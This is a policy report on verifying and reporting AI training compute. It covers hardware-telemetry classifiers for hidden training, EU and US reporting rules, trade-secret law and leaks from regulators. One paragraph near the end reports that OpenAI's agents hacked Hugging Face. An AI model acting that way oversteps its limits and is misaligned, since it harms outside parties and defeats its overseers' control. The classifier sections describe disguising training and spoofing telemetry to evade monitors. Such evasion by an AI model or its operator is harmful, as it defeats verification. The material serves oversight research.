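When a firm reports its training and inference separately, the verifier has to trust the split unless there is a way to check it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes the most optimistic case that ordinary data would be enough. It draws on interviews with six cloud providers between October 2023 and February 2024, many of which already collected readings such as power, network traffic and chip utilisation to keep their services running. Large training runs should stand out in this data because they keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with regular traffic among them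 and little to the outside world. The 50,000-chip jobs in the example log would be recognisable without sophisticated tools.

Under this proposal the regulator might receive very little information. A customer would declare, for example, that it was training several small models rather than one large one. The provider would compare the declaration with its own data, and could report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The weak point is that the provider may not be independent of the customer. Several leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the company that does, and the researchers warn that such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

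There was little evidence on classification in 2024. One classifier had identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but on a public dataset, most of which researchers had generated under standardised conditions. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautioned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if errors led to false reports to a regulator. As late as April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Several studies have since reported error rates.

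*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings NVIDIA chips always make available, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, covering training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. With that false-positive rate, a monitor that judged every half-minute separately would raise about 88 false flags per chip per day, so a practical one would have to combine many of these judgments before alerting anybody.

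Some of the runs were training that the researchers had disguised. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2% on previously unseen kinds of disguise, or 92.2% when the researchers included disguises built with inside knowledge of the classifier. Detection of those hardest cases ranged from 43% to 87%. Training spread over several GPUs was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

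Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defender has a lasting advantage, because an operator can spread out the extra computation that training needs but can't train the model without it. But the result depends on authentic readings, and someone who controls the machine's software could replace them with a recording of permitted work. The method therefore needs hardware that protects the readings from the operator.

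In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power with a current probe clamped around the cables of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, instead of using the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with about 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. They also recorded disguised training. A classifier trained on other disguises caught at least 99% of it for three of the four kinds tested, and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a test for a distinctive moment in each training step raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98%.

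The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69% in the cases that Gargiulo and Kulp list, which would stretch the example's 60 days to between 83 and 195. These measurements come from one GPU, so the slowdown on 50,000 might differ, but a developer racing its competitors would notice even a 28% slowdown.

Both classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead gave a detector examples of only the permitted work and had it flag anything else. On one H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter model, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. It caught all 188 training episodes hidden within permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

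The measured false-alarm rate may not hold for a busy chip, because the GPU was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours and served requests for less than half an hour. Even if it did hold across 50,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 5,700 alarms an hour. An alarm also means only that the chip was doing something undeclared, which could be a harmless scientific calculation.

Kimpson's more worrying finding is that if the operator corrupts the recording of permitted work from which the detector learns, the detector can miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recording and regularly test the detector with work they know to be forbidden.

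These studies show that a verifier can often check the training label without seeing code, data or weights, but none tested more than eight GPUs at a time. The label also does not give the amount of compute used, so a rule based on a compute threshold would still need a separate count.

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it never accesses the contents of the workload, but Chaudhuri and colleagues recognised models from the same kind of readings, taken more often. A verifier who takes the raw readings off site can later analyse them for other purposes, so the developer's secrets are safer if the classifier runs on site and only its result leaves. Sampling less often would also limit what the verifier could extract. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling from about 10 million readings a second to about 38,000, accuracy fell only to about 95%.

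### Rules that no total can check

If the classifiers worked perfectly, a verifier would have a reliable compute total for each firm, divided into training and inference. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects that even this would not be enough to stop covert AI development or use.

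Cankaya's argument starts from rules that the United States and China might want, including keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable by humans, registering every checkpoint with an independent body, deploying only approved systems, and banning uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. A verifier learns almost nothing about any of these from a FLOP total. The hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work. A fraud operation and a customer-service desk could run the same model on the same chips with the same amount of compute, and their reports would be identical.

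Cankaya wants evidence that identifies each pass of data through a model. The prover would commit to that evidence, keep it in its own building, and reveal selected records when challenged. Cankaya offers this as a draft for others to correct and asks whether it attempts too much.

Whether a compute total is useful depends on the rule it is meant to check. A total can't show what a model was used for, but it is the right evidence for rules about amounts, such as a duty to notify the government of large training runs or an agreement to limit their size. Cankaya's rule on reporting models during training would also need some way to decide which models are big enough to matter. The two proposals also assume different opponents. *Governing Through the Cloud* assumes a commercial provider that stands between the developer and its regulator under one legal system, whereas Cankaya assumes a hostile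 government that works with all of its companies and owns the chips.

For a domestic threshold rule, a band for each run seems to be enough, provided that the rule defines what counts and someone can check the utilisation figure when a run is close to the threshold. Between rival states, large totals are a problem even for rules about amounts of compute. Baker and colleagues point out that a threshold that is a small fraction of all AI compute can fall within the verifier's margin of error. A country with a million chips like those in the example, running at 40% utilisation, would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year. If the verifier could measure that only to within 5%, perhaps by estimating it from power use, the uncertainty could hide six runs the size of the example.

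## What do governments ask to be reported, and what secrecy do they promise?

The European Union requires developers of large AI models to report their training compute and can fine them for a false answer. The United States proposed a federal reporting rule in 2024 but never adopted it, and the policy that followed does not use compute. California and New York use compute thresholds only to decide which companies they regulate. None of these rules requires developers to submit workload logs routinely, although the European Commission could demand them in a particular case.

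### The European Union's reporting duty

The EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that put AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also notify the Commission.

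*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition with amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model has met or will meet the threshold, and the provider can add arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission learns of an unreported model, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

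Even at 30% utilisation, the example run reaches 10^25 FLOP in less than eight days, so the uncertainty about utilisation doesn't matter here. The duty would normally arise before training starts, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, discuss when a developer can be said to know that a model will reach the threshold. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They list six possible moments, ranging from the planning of the data centre, up to a year ahead, to the end of training. Early notice gives a regulator time to prepare, but the developer may still be guessing. They prefer the moment when the developer commits its chips to the run, because by then it has settled the design but not yet spent most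 of the money. The study is inconsistent about how early this is, giving days to two weeks before training in one passage and three to four weeks in another.

If the example developer committed its 50,000 chips on 15 February, it would have to notify the Commission by 1 March, the day training starts. The Commission would then know about the model two months before training ended.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A developer that trains a large model only for internal use could therefore argue that it has no duty to notify. That argument is much weaker for a developer that plans to sell the model in Europe, because Article 52 expressly covers thresholds that a provider knows it will reach.

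### How much the Commission needs to know

Article 52 does not list the figures a provider must send. Erben and colleagues suggest a long list, which includes the number and type of chips in each phase of training, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the timetable. They also suggest sending the assumptions behind the provider's estimate, such as the model's architecture and the size of its dataset. The Commission could use all this to check the total. But a thief who stole the file could read the example run's 17 trillion tokens directly, instead of having to work out the number from the size of a checkpoint.

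This seems like much more than the Commission needs for a run of this size. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the typical utilisation for large models. Even at 20%, 50,000 chips running for 60 days would perform about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times the threshold of 10^25. A provider could prove it had passed the threshold by reporting the type and number of its chips and the dates of the run, without disclosing its utilisation, architecture or data. Only a provider close to the threshold would have to report more.

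The technical documentation must include more detail. Better Regulation's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the compute used to train the model, the training time, "other relevant details related to the training" and the model's energy consumption. The documentation must also describe the model's design and training process. Providers keep the documentation themselves and supply it on request to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

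Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document approved by the Commission, or by other adequate means. On the Code's documentation form, providers give the AI Office their training compute to two significant figures, which is 1.0 × 10^26 for the example run. This rounding hides almost nothing, since a competitor who saw the figure and knew the model's size would estimate 16.7 trillion tokens instead of 17.3 trillion.

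### Checking the reported total

Erben and colleagues want every provider to estimate its compute twice, once from its hardware and once from the model's architecture. The official figure would be the harmonic mean of the two, a type of average that leans towards the smaller number. For 23 models with both kinds of estimate, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4. If the example run's estimates differed by that much, with the architecture-based one lower, their harmonic mean would be about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is far above the EU's threshold but below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Erben and colleagues think the EU should adopt.

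Comparing two estimates is better for catching mistakes than fraud. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence that the provider had broken the rules. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and if a provider lowered both by the same proportion, the comparison would show no gap. The researchers accept that detecting fraud directly would require giving the regulator, or a third party it trusts, access to the hardware.

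They also propose checking the total against the energy used in training. If the example developer reported 46 GWh for its chips, the Commission could divide that by 640 watts per chip and get 72 million chip-hours, which matches 50,000 chips running for 60 days. This would confirm the size and length of the run, though not its utilisation. However, Annex XI allows a provider that doesn't know its energy consumption to base the figure on its compute, in which case the Commission would be comparing the compute total with a number derived from it.

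Cloud providers' records would be stronger evidence, but Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act allows the regulator to demand them. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and cloud companies may refuse to protect their customers' secrets. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud provider to confirm the reported figure. This might help an honest developer avoid a more intrusive request, as long as the developer and provider are independent of each other.

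### What the Commission has been able to demand since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows it to request a provider's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request. The quoted wording is broad enough to include a workload log if the Commission can explain why it needs one. A large gap between a provider's two compute estimates would probably be reason enough.

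The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient. The Office can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so people who are not civil servants may examine a developer's secrets.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

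The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its first choice for assessing compliance is technical dialogue with providers, rather than formal requests, and that it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, and the AI Office had been receiving information from them for a year before it could fine anyone.

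### Who is bound to secrecy in Europe

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying it to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, they must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The duty covers anything officials learn in their work, so it should protect what a provider volunteers in a dialogue as well as its answers to formal requests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

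Article 78's confidentiality protection carries over the exceptions in the EU's trade-secrets directive, including one for revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The AI Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements. A developer's engineer could therefore tell the AI Office about an unreported training run without the developer's permission.

Under *Article 78*, the Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. They do not need the developer's consent. A company that trusts the Commission may trust a foreign regulator less, particularly if that regulator's government is promoting a competitor.

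The Commission also has to publish a list of models that pose systemic risks, while respecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A model's inclusion on the list usually means that its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Listing an unreleased model could also reveal that it exists. Under the EU's general rules on access to documents, anyone in the EU can ask for the Commission's files. The Commission can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

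The Act sets fines for providers but none for officials who leak. The EU's treaties require EU officials to maintain professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs, and specifically mention companies' cost components, of which utilisation would be a good example. An official who leaked it could face disciplinary action, and the developer could seek damages from the Union but would have to show that the leak caused its loss.

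### The American rule that never took effect

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. It set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. The example developer would have had to report its run, but not its cluster, which peaks at 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

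Erben and colleagues point out that the order would also have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines, and to report the training to the Commerce Department.

The department proposed a rule for developers in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell the department whether it was training a model above the threshold, had a large enough cluster, or planned either within six months. The department would then have sent it questions on subjects such as the security of the training process, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The rule would not have required workload logs.

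The confidentiality section relied on the Defense Production Act, which forbids the government from publishing information that a company has asked it to keep confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would be against the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks the secrecy rule, or any company that wilfully refuses to report, can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. This was a clearer deterrent for officials than anything in the EU's AI Act. The fine was trivial for a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, although its executives might have worried about prison.

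President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never adopted the rule.

### A review framework that the government keeps secret

Trump's order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, does not mention compute thresholds. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The example run could therefore fall within the framework or outside it, whatever its FLOP total.

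Under the order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to sue under a contract or another law.

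Semafor reported in August 2026 that officials had briefed a handful of companies on the finished framework and told them the government would not publish it. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not know enough to volunteer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with the government publishing thresholds, such as encryption key length, and keeping its assessment methods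 secret. For AI, De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, with classified tests behind it.

She doesn't think compute would be enough alone, partly because developers can add capabilities after the main run with little extra training. This is a good reason to test the models themselves, which also spares the developer from reporting its compute total. The objection is to the secret criteria, because a developer that doesn't know what triggers a review can't tell whether it has grounds to challenge a decision.

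De Mooy also doubts that participation is voluntary in practice. She notes that in the weeks after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's leading models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. A company in that position may not feel free to refuse a review, even if it finds the confidentiality terms too weak.

CNA reported in September 2026 that no single federal law specifically targeted companies developing highly capable AI, and that developers had no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour in their models. De Mooy describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would bring back a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and add independent audits.

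### What Americans can obtain through public-records law

The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a competitor, request an agency's records. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. Under a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government promised to protect it. A developer's utilisation rate would probably qualify, but a FLOP total it had already announced in a blog post would not.

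Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold information but does not require it to. That requirement comes mainly from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. A 1987 executive order also generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, so that it can object.

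The exemption lets an agency refuse requests from the public but not from Congress, and it doesn't stop one agency from passing a file to another. A developer worried that a compute report might reach a trade negotiator or a military planner would therefore need a separate restriction on who could use it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning also counts towards this threshold. If the example developer had reached only 38% utilisation, its run would have ended at about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a little further training would have taken it over the threshold. Heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

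Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. None of them has to report a FLOP total, a chip count or a training date. Each developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and the state would have no filing with which to check that decision.

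SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as well as details that could endanger public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which lets investigators later compare it with the public one. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from requests under California's public-records law, but the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets.

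CNA reported that each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. That is far below the EU's maximum penalty for a large company, although a developer would also have to consider the publicity.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California on thresholds and on letting developers redact trade secrets. It gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York doesn't require developers to report their compute totals or their logs.

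The table compares the five sets of rules. The fines are maximum amounts.

| Rule | Trigger | Compute data required | Who can see what the developer submits | Promise of secrecy | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | General-purpose model for documentation, 10^25 FLOP for notification | FLOP, training time and energy, plus other information on request | Commission, national authorities, appointed experts, partner regulators abroad | Article 78, with exceptions for whistleblowers and others | Providers: 3% of turnover or €15 million. Leaks: none in the Act |
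| US Commerce Department proposal (2024, never adopted) | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s | Quarterly notice of large runs and clusters, then answers to questions | Commerce Department, and others if the president lifted secrecy | Defense Production Act | $10,000 and a year in prison, for refusing to report or for leaking |
| US Executive Order 14409 (in force) | NSA decision based on cyber capabilities | None | Federal agencies taking part in the review | Nondisclosure terms in an unpublished framework | Developers: none in the order. Federal leakers: a year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act |
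| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Office of Emergency Services, legislature, governor, other agencies | Redactions, and exemption from public-records requests | Developers: $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | None | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Redactions | Developers: $1 million, then $3 million |

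## Have legal promises of secrecy held up?

In the United States, a company can sometimes win compensation when a regulator discloses its secrets, but usually only if the law promised secrecy when the company filed them. The company will struggle to prevent the disclosure. Hackers have also stolen confidential filings from regulators that intended to protect them. AI developers' contracts with outside evaluators, by contrast, may protect developers so well that the public doesn't learn what the evaluators found.

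### What a regulator owes a company

The leading American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. A company that wants to sell a pesticide has to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million producing such data. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to use one company's data when assessing a competitor's product, and to publish much of the data on health and safety. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

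The Court ruled that a trade secret can be property, but whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on when the company had submitted its data. Until October 1972, the pesticide law did not promise secrecy, so Monsanto had no good reason to expect it. From then until September 1978, companies could mark data as a trade secret and the law barred the agency from disclosing it, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After September 1978, the law set out how the agency could use and publish the data, and a company that registered a pesticide accepted those terms.

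The Trade Secrets Act sets criminal penalties for leaks, but it didn't protect Monsanto's earliest filings because the Supreme Court did not regard the Act as a promise of secrecy to companies. The Court also refused to block the disclosures in advance, since Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

Suppose the developer in the running example reports its 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP under a federal law that promises secrecy, and a year later Congress votes to publish all such reports. The developer could probably seek compensation, but its competitors would have the figure long before a court decided what it was worth. The developer would have a much weaker claim if the original law had listed exceptions, as the Defense Production Act does by letting the president lift secrecy.

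A developer could object that it never accepted any terms. *Monsanto* relied partly on the idea that registering a pesticide is a benefit a company chooses to seek. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers, because selling ordinary produce is not a special government benefit. Developers don't need a federal licence to release an AI model, which puts them closer to the raisin growers. The government would presumably reply that a model capable of cyberattacks is more like a pesticide.

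### What counts as confidential

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) set the current test for withholding business records from the public. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much it paid each shop in the food-stamp programme every year, and the department refused to say. At the time, many courts let an agency withhold such information only if releasing it was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm. The trial judge found that competitors could make some use of the figures but that the harm would not be substantial, and ordered their release.

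The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The majority found no requirement of substantial harm in the statute and relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential". It was enough that the shops kept the figures private and the government had promised to do the same. The Court left open whether the promise was necessary. Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, would have required genuine harm to the company's interests.

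The ruling makes compute reports much easier to protect. If a journalist requested the example developer's utilisation rate, the developer would not have to prove that a competitor could profit from knowing it. But the journalist could no longer argue that releasing an old or harmless figure would do little damage. A 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act still requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, and lower courts have differed over what kind of harm counts for business information.

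### Promises with exceptions

Companies can rely less on secrecy when a state law allows publication "in the public interest." Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report information about their prices and allows the state to publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the drug industry's claim that the publication provision was a taking. Judge Bea, who dissented on a free-speech question, agreed on the takings claim because Oregon's trade-secret law had long had a public-interest exception, so companies there could not reasonably expect absolute protection.

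The court was judging the provision as a whole, and Oregon had not published any trade secrets. A company might still have a case if the state published that company's figures. The industry's association, PhRMA (2026), reads the ruling more pessimistically, saying in its petition to the Supreme Court that drug manufacturers can now never bring takings claims over their trade secrets. In June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its opinion (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*).

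### xAI against California

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued California on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, a law that took effect three days later. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how many data points there are and whether the developer cleaned the data.

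xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that its data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, so forcing it to publish them without payment is a taking. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that terms such as "dataset" and "high-level summary" are too vague to follow. xAI said that consumers care how a model performs, and that only competitors could use technical details of its data.

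The claim about dataset size matters for compute reporting because the two figures are related. If the example developer published its 17 trillion training tokens and its compute total then leaked, anyone could use the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × T to work out the size of the model:

N ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^12, or about a trillion parameters

If the developer gave only a range of 10 to 100 trillion tokens, the estimate would run from 0.17 to 1.7 trillion parameters. AB 2013 allows ranges, so a developer could comply without making its compute total much more revealing.

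Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own were unusual in their contents, size or cleaning. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company has to describe a secret in some detail to persuade a court to protect it, although courts can seal evidence.

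Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which receives less protection than other speech. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech argument, but the company needed to show that it was likely to win. He also thought the vagueness claim was premature, and pointed out that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

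xAI appealed. California replied that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product which help people compare AI systems, and that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to reveal. In its answer, xAI said that even a partial list of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI when they heard the case on 18 November 2026. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The court had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the rest of the case is on hold.

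A victory for xAI would not necessarily protect a developer from having to file a confidential compute report. AB 2013 makes developers publish information to everyone, including their competitors, and xAI complained that it had no way to mark anything as confidential, which a regulator's filing system would normally allow. Bernal also distinguished disclosure to the public from reporting to the government. Under *Stolfi*, direct disclosure to the public faces the strictest constitutional test unless it counts as commercial speech. PhRMA says the same ruling applies a looser test to all government reporting requirements about specific products.

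Companies can sometimes challenge requirements to report to a government, though. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the strictest First Amendment test to a California law that required social-media companies to report their content moderation policies, including how they deal with contested subjects such as hate speech. A government could probably demand a FLOP total more easily, because it is a fact about a product. A requirement that developers report their views on the dangers of their models might be harder to defend.

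### Thefts from regulators

Legal penalties for disclosure deter officials more than they deter foreign hackers. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies could submit test filings to check that the system would accept them, and some contained unannounced financial results. The hackers copied the filings and passed them to traders.

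The SEC noticed the intrusion in 2016 and fixed the flaw, but did not learn until August 2017 that somebody might have traded on the stolen information. It told the public the following month. In January 2019 it sued nine defendants, including a Ukrainian hacker, alleging that traders had used at least 157 stolen earnings announcements to make at least $4.1 million. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges against the hacker and another Ukrainian, and in 2020 the State Department offered up to $1 million for information leading to the arrest of each.

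A European case looks more like espionage. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which assesses new medicines for the EU, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had seen documents from the application to approve their COVID-19 vaccine, but nobody had breached the companies' own systems. Some of the documents, including emails, appeared online in January 2021. The agency said the leakers had altered some of the emails in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* later reported, citing people close to the investigation, that Chinese spies and a Russian intelligence service had both targeted the agency.

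A central store of compute reports would be an attractive target for a rival state because one break-in could expose every large developer in a country. Without it, spies who wanted the chip counts, dates and utilisation rates for every large run would have to break into many companies, some with better security than a government office. The regulator would also have put all the figures in the same units. Its correspondence about doubtful figures might be even more useful to spies, since it would show what the regulator can detect.

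A theft by a state could also be harder to notice. The traders in the EDGAR case made suspicious profits that investigators could trace. A government that read the compute reports and quietly adjusted its own AI programme wouldn't leave that kind of evidence. It could instead release altered reports, as the vaccine leakers did, and the developer could disprove them only by publishing the real ones.

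Neither theft shows that regulators should stop collecting information, because the stolen earnings announcements were valuable for a few days at most and the vaccine reached the market on schedule. Regulators can limit the damage of a theft by collecting ranges instead of exact figures, or by deleting detailed answers after checking them.

### Developers and their evaluators

An outside evaluator gets its access through a contract, so the developer has much more influence over what the public learns. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Both companies were discussing embedded evaluation, in which an outside firm's staff work inside the developer's offices. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar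 with the talks, that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

According to those people, the companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors. Under the measures they discussed, a developer's employees would watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. These precautions seem reasonable, and they would protect secrets without affecting what anyone publishes. Disputes are harder to settle when a fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Another source told Reuters that such overlaps had led to arguments and redactions.

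Anthropic and OpenAI dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said it was inaccurate to describe all of its discussions as seeking significant control. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

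The two sources said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed, according to one person. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such a clause, what an evaluator can publish depends largely on who decides what is confidential.

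An investigation earlier in the year shows how a developer can influence a report without formal control. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits, and they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

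### When trade secrecy hides too much

The first disclosures under AB 2013 suggest that developers can satisfy a transparency law while revealing very little. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset, and both listed only broad categories such as public information, data from partners and synthetic data. An artist could not learn from these disclosures whether a company had trained on her drawings. The law requires only a high-level summary, so they may well be enough, and they make xAI's warning that the law will destroy its secrets harder to believe.

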